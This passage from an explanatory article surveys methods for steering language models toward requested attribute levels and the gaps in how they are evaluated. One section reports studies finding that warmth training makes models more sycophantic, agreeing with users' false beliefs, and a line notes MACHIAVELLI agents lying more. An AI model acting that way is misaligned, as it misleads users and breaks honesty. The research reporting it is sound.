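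Targeting two attributes at once weakened the effect on each. With α at 0.5, an agent steered away from both deception and non-physical harm (such as bullying) scored 88 for deception and 98 for non-physical harm. Agents steered away from just one attribute scored 79 for deception and 89 for non-physical harm. The program averages the classifiers' probabilities, so each attribute gets half the influence it would have alone. The method has no way to give one attribute priority over another.

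α works like a weight. A user can ask for less deception and choose how strongly to steer toward it, but can't ask for a specific level, such as 0.3.

### Picking the nearest answer

*Steerable Pluralism*, from the same company, Kitware, does let users request levels. A language model scores the candidate answers on each attribute, and a program picks the answer closest to the target. Suppose a user asks for care 1.0 and respect for authority 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If answer A scores 0.8 for care and 0.9 for authority, its distance from the target is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. If answer B scores 0.6 and 0.5, its distance is 0.40. The program picks B, even though A shows more care.

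The team tested this on two datasets with human labels, HelpSteer2 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. The second contains chatbot answers to questions from Reddit. For each answer, three crowd workers recorded a related moral rule, whether the answer agreed with the rule, and which of six values the rule involved, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The team combined these notes into a level for each value.

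A choice counted as correct if the chosen answer's human labels were closest to the target. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table compares the method with describing the target in the prompt, using a sample of 50 or 60 targets.

| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Scoring, then picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
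| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

An accuracy of 58% is not much use. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since when two answers are almost equally far from the target, one rater changing their mind can flip which is labeled correct. But the larger model did better on HelpSteer2, which suggests that the small one was bad at scoring. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

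Separating the scoring from the choice clearly helps when users want low levels of an attribute. Language models tend to choose the more helpful or moral answer even when the target requires the opposite, and describing the target in the prompt didn't overcome this. The scoring method was about equally accurate for high and low targets.

The method is slow at first because it sends a separate prompt with five scored examples for each attribute. But the program can store the resulting scores, so trying a new target on the same answers takes only arithmetic.

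Both selection methods can only choose from the options on the list. If every candidate answer is long, a user who asks for verbosity 0.1 gets the shortest one. To produce something that isn't on the list, the developer has to intervene while the model is still writing.

### Adding a direction

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates in turn. These numbers are its *activations*. If formal and informal writing produce different activations on average, a developer can subtract one average from the other. The result is a *steering vector*, which points from informal toward formal. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the basic method, which adds a fixed multiple of this vector as the model writes:

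new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Here α is the strength of the push. If a model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for formal text and (1, 1) for informal text, the steering vector is the difference between them, (2, 0). If the current activations are (1.5, 4) and α is 0.5, they become (2.5, 4). The first number moves toward its formal average, and the second doesn't change.

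In 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models* described a way to steer a model through its activations. Before each word, a program calculated how to change the model's stored activations so that an attribute classifier would be more likely to recognise the attribute, while keeping the text likely under the original model. This required repeated passes through the model. Adding a fixed, ready-made vector takes very little computation, which is one reason that approach caught on. Anthropic's persona vectors, for example, are vectors of this kind for character traits.

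The push α is a poor control for users, however. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that developers still choose it by trial and error. If it's too low, it has little effect, and if it's too high, the model performs worse. In the related method of *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising a scaling factor slightly was enough to produce its full effect. Changing the number of layers steered gave much smoother control.

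A fixed push is also the same size wherever the activations start, so text that is already formal gets pushed as hard as text that isn't. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proposes moving the activations to a chosen point between the two averages instead. In the example above, halfway between informal and formal is 2. A first activation of 1.5 would move up by 0.5, and one of 2.7 would move down by 0.7. The fixed push adds 1 to each, which would leave them at 2.5 and 3.7.

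*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. Shifting a model's activations by a constant amount can steer the robot, but it often makes the robot worse at its task because the shift doesn't adapt to what is happening. The paper's method adjusts the shift over time according to the gap between the current and desired values of a quantity such as height.

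Setting the activations precisely doesn't guarantee a precise level of the attribute. Readers might find text generated at the midpoint between formal and informal activations almost entirely formal, because that midpoint is defined by the network's activations rather than by readers' judgments.

### Aiming at a level

A developer can instead train something to predict how the finished text will score, and use the prediction to correct the model as it writes. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, call their version of this Pre-Control. (This is Rongzhi Zhang of Georgia Tech, who worked on neither *Diverging Preferences* nor *R²A*.)

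Pre-Control uses a *value function*, a small network that reads the activations partway through a reply and predicts the attribute scores of the finished reply. A language model answered each training prompt once, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the answers. Each position in each answer served as a training example for the value function.

Pre-Control trains its value function with *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each prediction with later predictions and the final score, rather than the final score alone. Three steps from the end of a reply, the training target is 10% the next prediction, 9% the one after that, and 81% the final score. A hundred steps from the end, the final score has almost no direct weight, so the value function learns mainly from its own later predictions, which are usually based on better information.

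As the model writes, a program uses the value function to correct the activations *h*:

h ← h − α × gradient of (V(h) − τ)²

V(h) is the predicted score, and τ is the target. The gradient shows how the squared error would change if each activation changed slightly, and α now scales the correction. If the target for verbosity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the value function predicts 0.8, the correction pushes verbosity down. If it predicts 0.4, the correction pushes verbosity up, about a third as hard because the error is a third as large. A prediction of 0.5 produces no correction. With several attributes, the program adds up their squared errors and reduces the total.

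The program repeats the correction until the prediction is very close to the target, so the size of each step isn't critical. In one test, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0% when the step size varied by a factor of 100.

Zhang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, on general prompts from HelpSteer2 and on coding tasks. Each target was a list of five scores from 0 to 4. For the general prompts, these were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, in that order. A reply succeeded only if all five scores matched the target exactly, and the team counted only prompts where the unsteered reply had missed it. The table gives success rates for Llama. The "numbers in the prompt" column is much like the "formality: 2/7" baseline in *From Words to Widgets*.

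| Task | Target | Numbers in the prompt | Best rival that edits activations | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| General | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| General | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Coding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Coding | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Coding | 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.8% |

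Pre-Control ranked first in every comparison, but it usually missed the target. The paper describes its accuracy as "high", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 8%. It also reports improvements of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline, but the largest improvement in its tables is about three times.

Matching all five scores at once is a strict test. If each score had an independent 60% chance of being right, all five would be right only 8% of the time. The average distance from the target is a less strict measure, and it shows mixed results. For the coding target of all 2s, the total error across the five attributes fell from 2.95 points to 1.95, a real improvement. For the first general target, it fell only from 2.19 to 2.16, which is too small a change for a reader to notice.

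These scores don't come directly from people. ArmoRM provided the scores for training and also graded the results. AlignDiff's scorer-based tests have a similar weakness. ArmoRM learned partly from HelpSteer2's human ratings, but the ratings in the coding dataset came from an AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues found that the steered replies were more varied than the originals, but they report no separate test of fluency or general ability. One of their examples suggests a possible drawback. A user asked what a phrase about backup power in a datacentre meant. The original reply explained each term and scored 4, 4, 4, 3, 3. The steered reply hit its target of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, but it mostly restated the phrase as a fact about the datacentre. It counts as a success by its scores, since the target was a slightly less helpful and less correct answer, but it would disappoint someone who only wanted a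 shorter explanation.

The method takes little enough compute to be practical. Training the value function took 0.34 GPU hours, and generating 434 replies took 0.09 GPU hours with steering, compared with 0.02 without. When the team showed the model its previous reply and steered it again, the number of general replies that had hit the first target rose to nearly 80 by the third round.

For now, Pre-Control may be more useful for making training data than for serving users directly, since a developer can discard samples that miss the target. Training on 15,000 steered samples produced a model that needs no steering. It achieved better combinations of coherence and complexity than a model trained on the best of 50,000 ordinary samples, using about a quarter of the compute.

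### When attributes interfere

Steering vectors may partly cancel when added together. Suppose the vector for helpfulness is (1, 0) and the vector for low toxicity is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so the model gets less than half the intended push toward helpfulness.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, deal with this in a method called MAT-Steer. During training, a penalty discourages overlap between the vectors, which pushes them toward right angles. Each vector also gets a *gate*, a number that the program calculates from the current activations:

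new activations = old activations + g₁ × vector 1 + g₂ × vector 2

If a word shows no sign of toxicity, for example, the gate for toxicity can stay near 0 and leave the word alone. Another penalty keeps the gates from opening more than necessary. Keeping the vectors at right angles prevents them from cancelling each other at the layer where the program adds them, but later layers can still mix their effects.

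Nguyen and colleagues trained the vectors for helpfulness and similar attributes on HelpSteer's human ratings and used GPT-4o to judge the results. GPT-4o chose MAT-Steer's replies over those of the best rival steering method 55.82% of the time. This is a modest improvement, since two equally good methods would each win half the time.

MAT-Steer also can't aim for a specific level, such as a helpfulness of 3. It learns from a group of good examples and a group of bad ones, so it can only push toward helpfulness in general. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, it matched all five requested scores 5% to 19% of the time, often second only to Pre-Control. It took 0.07 GPU hours for the same 434 replies, slightly less than Pre-Control.

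*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which replaces separate vectors with one classifier trained to recognise all the attributes from the model's activations. To steer the model, a program calculates which change to the activations would raise the classifier's scores for the requested attributes and lower its scores for unwanted ones. Because the classifier isn't linear, the best direction for that change depends on the current activations and on which attributes the user has combined.

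Oozeer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to build two datasets of questions, one for six conversational tones, such as casual or empathetic, and one for ten debating styles. The models being steered then answered these questions when told to use a particular tone or style. That instruction served as the label for each answer, so no person judged whether a reply labeled "empathetic" was empathetic.

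A second classifier measured how much steering raised the probability of the requested tones. The table shows the average increase for OLMo-2-7B, an open model. The last column shows the largest average increase possible with this classifier.

| Tones requested | Average of steering vectors | K-Steering | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
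| Three | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

K-Steering's measured gains shrink sharply as the number of tones grows, mostly because of how they are measured. The classifier's six probabilities must add up to 1, so three tones can't average more than 0.33 each, and they start at an average of 0.17. K-Steering achieved 44% of the possible increase for one tone, 63% for two and 54% for three. For debating styles, the figures are 62%, 63% and 39%, so adding a third style did make steering harder there.

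K-Steering beat the averaged vectors in nearly all of these tests, but an AI judge that read the replies supported this result less strongly. The team gave the judge 15 cases, choosing the combinations where the classifier measured the biggest difference between the two methods. The judge picked the same winner as the classifier in ten. When the replies had to combine three attributes, it picked the averaged vectors in three of five cases. The two methods also performed about equally well when the team steered every layer of the model instead of one.

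K-Steering didn't reduce accuracy on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B got 57.3% right without steering and exactly the same with K-Steering, regardless of the number of tones. With averaged vectors, it got 53% to 56%. The identical scores may mean that K-Steering hardly affected this kind of question. The test is less informative about longer answers, where a forced tone could do more damage.

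The main drawback of steering is that it can make text incoherent. To limit this, the team used a program that searched, for each combination of attributes, for the strongest steering that still produced text GPT-4o-mini rated as coherent. When the team applied several large corrections in a row, K-Steering's overall score, which includes coherence, dropped to zero.

The right strength also depends heavily on the layer at which the developer intervenes. In one set of tests, the best strength was 0.7 with a classifier trained at layer 4, but 25 with one trained at layer 27. Before offering strength to users as a setting, developers would therefore have to calibrate it for each layer and combination of attributes, then convert it to a scale on which equal steps look roughly equal to readers.

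## Does a change of setting do what people meant, and nothing else?

Suppose a user raises a chatbot's warmth from 0.5 to 0.7 and dislikes the next reply. The scorer may have learned to measure something other than what people call warmth (a *measurement gap*). The model's reply may not have scored 0.7 (a *control gap*). Or 0.7 may not match what the user had in mind when choosing that number or typing "a bit warmer" (a *wording gap*).

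Moving SteerLM's toxicity setting from one end to the other changed measured toxicity by only 0.04, which is a control gap. The limp that AlignDiff's agent shows when humanness is set to 0.5 is more of a wording gap, since the walk may match the requested score but not what the user pictured.

### Why a scorer can't check itself

Write *h* for the strength that people see in a reply, *f* for the scorer's number and *t* for the target. Then:

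h − t = (h − f) + (f − t)

The user cares about the left side. Testing a system with its own scorer measures only f − t, the control gap. Suppose the scorer overrates exclamation marks and gives 0.7 to a reply that readers would rate 0.4. If the target was 0.7, the measured error is 0, but the real error is 0.3. Testing another thousand replies this way won't reveal the error, because the calculation never uses readers' ratings, *h*.

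Steering also tends to widen the measurement gap, because choosing behaviour by its score can favour behaviour that the scorer rates wrongly, as with AlignDiff's plans. Good accuracy on held-out human judgments is therefore only partly reassuring, since those judgments cover ordinary examples, not steered behaviour. People have to look at the steered behaviour itself, as they did in the video-sorting test.

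The measurement gap can be large even for a published metric. SocioT Warmth uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to compare how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate AI-written replies for empathy, then checked whether automatic scorers picked the same reply from each pair. SocioT Warmth agreed with people 31% of the time, while guessing would have agreed about half the time. GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%.

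SocioT Warmth was designed to measure warmth, not empathy, so this comparison is a little unfair. Still, a developer who used it to train an "empathy" control would push the control in the wrong direction more often than not, and a test with the same metric would show the control working perfectly. Shi and colleagues also noticed that people used the rating scale very differently but usually agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. Parikh and Grauman expected the same pattern for smiles.

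### How much is "slightly"?

People often describe the change they want in words, which then have to be turned into amounts. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how a language model does this. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, controlled how an imaginary team divided its time between three tasks. It received requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs.

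The ten words produced only five different median answers when the prompt didn't state the current percentage and the model was set to pick its most likely output. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. Stronger words gave 60% to 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as advice to keep things moderate. With more randomness in the output, there were six different medians.

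The model preserved a rough order, and it's unclear how much more anyone should expect. Tabach doesn't compare the model with people, many of whom would struggle to say whether "mildly" is more than "marginally". The 50% answer is also hard to interpret, because no run included a request for an increase without one of the ten words. The model may give the same answer to any vague request for an increase.

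The results were more worrying when the prompt stated the current percentage. At a starting point of 0% or 5%, strong words produced answers about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. At 50%, the difference was 5 points. At 75%, there was no difference, and every word from "slightly" to "drastically" took the team to 80%.

Tabach reports that the starting point explained about ten times as much of the variation in the final percentage as the choice of word, such as "drastically". Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that obeys a request to increase 75% has to end above 75%. But the word could still have made a difference there, since "drastically" could have meant 95%. When the starting point was 25% or lower, the word explained far more than the starting point did.

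At 89%, some words stopped working. The weaker words, up to "moderately", always produced a small increase, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, and "dramatically" produced none in 29 of 30. The usual explanation in the model's output was that the percentages had to add up to 100. Yet "drastically" produced an increase in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%, a difference from "dramatically" that users could not have guessed.

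This is one small model doing one task, and a larger model might do better. But some wording gap would remain, because "slightly" means different amounts to different people and in different situations. People also mean a smaller change by "drastically" when the attribute is already close to its limit.

### Does a 6 look like a 6?

Numbers avoid the vagueness of words, but only if the model treats them as amounts. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* compares two ways of setting an attribute from 1 to 7. The simpler one writes the number into the prompt. The other adjusts the probability of each next word, leaving the network's internal activations alone:

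log p(new) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Here "with" and "without" refer to an instruction such as "Be formal". Suppose "Hey" has a 20% chance of coming next without the instruction and a 5% chance with it, so the instruction divides the chance by four. Setting λ to 2 divides the original 20% by four twice, giving 1.25%, and setting λ to 0.5 divides it by two, giving 10%. The program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The method needs no extra training and works for any attribute the user can name.

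The team generated text with Qwen3-8B while controlling 35 attributes, one to three at a time, and had an AI judge rate each attribute from 1 to 7. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point on the control raised the rating by one point. The average slope was 0.32 with numbers in the prompt and 0.61 with adjusted probabilities. Moving the control from 1 to 7 therefore raised the rating by about 1.9 points with the prompt and 3.7 points with adjusted probabilities, out of a possible 6.

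Control weakened as users set more attributes at once:

| Attributes set together | Slope, numbers in the prompt | Slope, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The method of adjusting probabilities had some odd failures that the averages don't show. It worked very well for tenseness, raising the slope from 0.10 to 0.99, and for anger, from 0.17 to 0.81. But it did worse than the prompt for warmth (0.25 against 0.40) and friendliness (0.10 against 0.34), and slightly reversed the control for generosity. The model may be so friendly by default that adding "Be friendly" hardly changes its word probabilities, which leaves little for λ to multiply. This method would be a poor choice for ChatGPT's menu, since warmth is one of its four attributes.

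Three of the paper's authors checked the AI judge by rating 126 of the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed moderately with the judge (kappa 0.410). That's roughly how well Nvidia's raters agreed with one another before filtering, so the judge may be about as reliable as one more human rater. The gap between 0.32 and 0.61 is probably real despite this noise, since the same judge rated both methods. It's less clear that human ratings would give a slope of exactly 0.61, and the authors aren't typical readers.

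The slider that users get also has a narrower range than the one in this test. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10, and 0 left the text unsteered. The finished interface runs only from 0 to 3, because negative values were hard to interpret and the effect levelled off above about 3.3. The slope over this narrower range could be quite different from the slope in the test.

Twelve people then tried to reproduce sample texts with either the new interface or an ordinary chat. Their texts met an average of 3.61 out of four criteria with the interface and 3.31 with the chat. The gain is small and can't be attributed to the sliders alone, because the interface also suggested preferences, highlighted affected words and kept a history of versions. The interviews are more revealing about the wording gap. One participant wanted the chat to cut a reply to half its length, but it cut the reply to 20% of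 its length. Another had to try the "professional" slider at its maximum first to find out what the scale meant. Showing users a sample at each end of a slider would be an easy improvement.

### Measuring what else moved

A slope shows whether the requested attribute changed, but not whether other attributes changed too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures both. It treats each text as a point in a *goal space*, with one dimension per attribute. The four attributes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. The scales are based on 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book chapters and television recaps, after dropping the most extreme 5% of values. A change of 0.1 is about one US school grade in reading difficulty, or 143 words in length.

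Each test has a starting text, a target and the model's rewrite, which are three points in this space. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the target. Chang and colleagues split it into a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change

side effect = error at right angles to it ÷ size of the actual change

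Say a text starts at 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.5. It falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. It also raises formality by 0.2, which the user didn't request. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36, so the side effect is 0.2 ÷ 0.36, or 0.55. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22.

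The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the change the user wanted and the change the model made. A score of 0 means the text moved exactly along the requested line, and a score of 1 means none of the movement was along it. The 0.55 in the example corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees. Because the score is a proportion, a tiny edit in the wrong direction scores as badly as a huge one. It therefore makes sense to read the score alongside the steering error.

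### Right amount, wrong direction

Chang and colleagues gave each model 2,048 requests, made from 64 texts with 32 targets each. Every request changed three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. The team graded the results in the same broad bands to avoid penalising models for the vagueness of these words. The test therefore doesn't measure the gap between the wording and the exact target, which makes it more lenient than it first appears.

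The models still did badly. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Choosing levels at random would have given 0.770. Larger models were better at getting the amount of change right, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version, but they were hardly any better at avoiding side effects. The lowest median side-effect score for a single attempt was 0.718, which is an angle of 46 degrees, so even the best model's typical rewrite moved about as far in other directions as in the requested one.

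The newest models in the test, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, date from the first half of 2025, so today's models may have much lower errors. But the newer models tested improved mainly on miscalibration, so side effects may remain.

Some of the side effects occurred because Llama-3.3-70B tended to change difficulty and formality together. When asked to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 for requests that moved the two attributes in the same direction and 0.535 for requests that moved them in opposite directions, such as "harder to read but less formal".

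Better prompts didn't fix this. The team tried eight kinds of prompt on the small Llama model, including some that gave specific editing advice and some that made the model plan its edits first. The best prompt cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, partly by dropping an instruction not to change anything else. That instruction seems to have made the model edit less overall, since it reduced side effects a little but also reduced the change the user wanted.

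When the team generated four rewrites with the small model and kept the one closest to the target, the median steering error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with a single attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. These results show that the model can produce better rewrites than it usually does. Chang and colleagues also assume that every target is reachable, which the results don't establish, and some of the remaining error may come from targets that no rewrite could hit.

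### Training away the error

Training can make good rewrites more common if they are possible but rare. Chang and colleagues trained the small Llama model with reinforcement learning on 3,072 requests, rewarding it for low steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them. The table gives average scores on 64 texts that the model hadn't seen in training. These averages aren't comparable with the medians above, which come from the harder task.

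| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error cut that error by 60%, to well below the error of the best of 128 attempts. The side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, instead of improving.

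The untrained model's low side-effect score is misleading because the model copied the source text for 13.2% of requests, which the trained model never did. A copy has no side effects, but its miscalibration is exactly 1. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, so its edits were on average about as far off as copying. If copies count as 0, the average side effect of its real edits was about 0.17. By that comparison, training led to much larger edits with about the same proportion of unwanted change.

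The last two rows of the table show why a developer can't fix one kind of error at a time. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects learned to avoid them almost perfectly, but its miscalibration was worse than if it had done nothing. The model rewarded only for hitting the right amount more than doubled its side effects. Surprisingly, its miscalibration was also worse than that of the model trained on both. Chang and colleagues suspect that a reward that leaves out one attribute gives the model too little guidance.

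They also tested the trained model on requests that changed both attributes. The difference in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests nearly vanished, falling from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately. The scores behind this are less encouraging. Side effects for opposite-direction requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317, while those for same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The gap closed mostly because the easy requests got worse. (Copying may have flattered the earlier scores here as well.)

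### What a formula can't see

Chang and colleagues compute all four attributes with formulas. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. Formality increases with nouns and adjectives and decreases with pronouns and verbs. The team chose formulas so that any error would come from the model and not from an unreliable scorer. This isolates the control gap well but leaves the measurement gap unexamined.

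One of their own examples shows the difference. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The formality score fell sharply. But the filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, and the test counted this as a side effect. Few readers would find the chatty version nearly three grade levels harder to read. They might well complain about the filler, which no formula in the test measures.

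As a check, the team asked an AI judge which of two versions of a text was harder to read, more formal and so on. The judge agreed with the formulas 73% of the time on difficulty and formality, 67% on variety of vocabulary and 84% on length. These figures don't show how large the measurement gap is, because many of the disagreements must have been the judge's own mistakes. It was the small Llama model, and it disagreed even with a word count 16% of the time. Human judges would be a better check, and Chang and colleagues' method would work just as well with a scorer trained on human judgments.

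### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

The side effects described so far are matters of style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a much more serious side effect on accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the results, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o itself. The trained models scored higher on SocioT Warmth. Human raters also found them warmer, which matters because that metric did so badly on empathy.

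The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

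A developer could easily miss this problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge tests, and all five did about as well on a maths test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A warmth scorer wouldn't have detected it either, because the replies were warmer.

Training itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the extra errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced warmth's average effect on the error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the prompt, which is closer to what a user's setting might do, had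 similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi and colleagues dispute this interpretation. Their paper responds to the 2025 preprint, which was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They point out that the study never trained a model on the original replies without changing their tone. Shi and colleagues trained three small models this way, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models, for the tests named in both studies.

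| Test | Original models | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unchanged replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than from warmth.

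Shi and colleagues' control is good, but it doesn't refute the original finding. They used almost ten times as many conversations, so their training may have done general damage that Ibrahim and colleagues' lighter training did not, given that the cold models held up well. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for two of the three tests in the table, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers to conversational questions. If warmth mainly makes a model reluctant to contradict someone, a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to detect the effect.

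Some of Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that warmth can hurt performance. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it, its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. A mismatch in training data can't explain that drop. In another experiment, with training data closer to the tests, training on warm replies lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether they stick to what they believe under pressure. The scores were higher in every case when the training replies were warm only for emotional questions and direct, firm or professional for the rest.

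Most likely, warmth can reduce accuracy, careless training can reduce it about as much, and neither loss is inevitable. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, one of eight prompts tested. *FIGS* (2026) contains 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning, where one reply reaches a justified conclusion and the other just agrees with the user. So a reply can clearly be warm without just agreeing. But people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learned from human conversation may still link warmth with agreement unless someone trains it not to.

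### When the linked change is part of the request

Not every linked change is a fault. When the MACHIAVELLI agents killed less, they also did less physical harm and lied more. Doing less physical harm is part of what "less killing" means, but lying more isn't. Counting every other attribute that moved would not distinguish between these two changes.

One way to tell whether a side effect is avoidable is to ask whether a skilled person could make the requested change without it. Nobody can reduce killing without also reducing the physical harm it causes. But a physicist can write a completely informal email that is very hard to follow, so difficulty doesn't require formality. Likewise, a good doctor can be warm while telling a patient that they are wrong.

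This isn't quite enough, because users may want a linked change even when it is avoidable. Someone who asks for a harder text for a graduate seminar might be glad that it also became more formal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, users who want difficulty to rise by 0.4 generally expect formality to rise by 0.2. The real target is then 0.7 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the same rewrite has a steering error of 0.10 instead of 0.22 and a side effect of 0.12 instead of 0.55. Most of the apparent error and side effect came from assuming that users wanted formality to stay the same.

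Developers could show people two rewrites that are equally hard to read, one more formal than the other, and ask which is closer to what they meant. This is the same kind of comparison used to train an attribute scorer. If people disagree, formality should probably have its own setting.

Warmth is harder, because people's preferences aren't a safe guide to it. Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their recipe for warm replies, and most people would accept "that sounds exhausting" as part of warmth. Many would probably also enjoy hearing that they were right. If developers asked users which reply felt warmer, users might well pick the one that agreed with a false belief, and a scorer trained on those answers would learn to reward agreement. It makes more sense to decide in advance that the warmth setting must not change accuracy, and then to test the answers at every level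 of warmth, including when the user is sad and holds a false belief.

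## Do the controls work for combinations and extremes missing from the training data?

No training set covers more than a small part of what users can request. SteerLM has seven attributes with ten levels each, which allows ten million settings, but Dong and colleagues trained it on about 398,000 conversations. Even if every conversation had a different set of scores, 96% of the settings would be missing. The real share is probably higher, because many answers must have had identical scores, with toxicity and violence at or near 0.

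This count somewhat overstates the problem, since few people will want combinations such as quality 2 with violence 7. The model also doesn't have to learn all ten million combinations separately. If each attribute affected the text independently, it could learn the ten levels of each attribute, 70 in total, and combine them.

SteerLM's training does little to make the controls work beyond the training data, because its last step uses only score combinations that occur there. Wang and colleagues also pointed out in *HelpSteer2* that the original method doesn't explicitly make answers match the requested scores. Their SteerLM 2.0 has the original model write several answers to a request, then trains a new version to favour those that fit the requested scores. This could help with a missing combination, but only if some of those answers come close to it.

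### Four kinds of new request

Suppose a robot's training clips have softness and speed values of either 0.2 or 0.8, in every combination except soft and fast. A request for softness 0.8 and speed 0.8 then combines two values that appear in the training data, but never together. Softness 0.5 lies between the training values, and speed 0.95 lies above them. Some requests are impossible, such as a walk softer and faster than the robot's joints allow.

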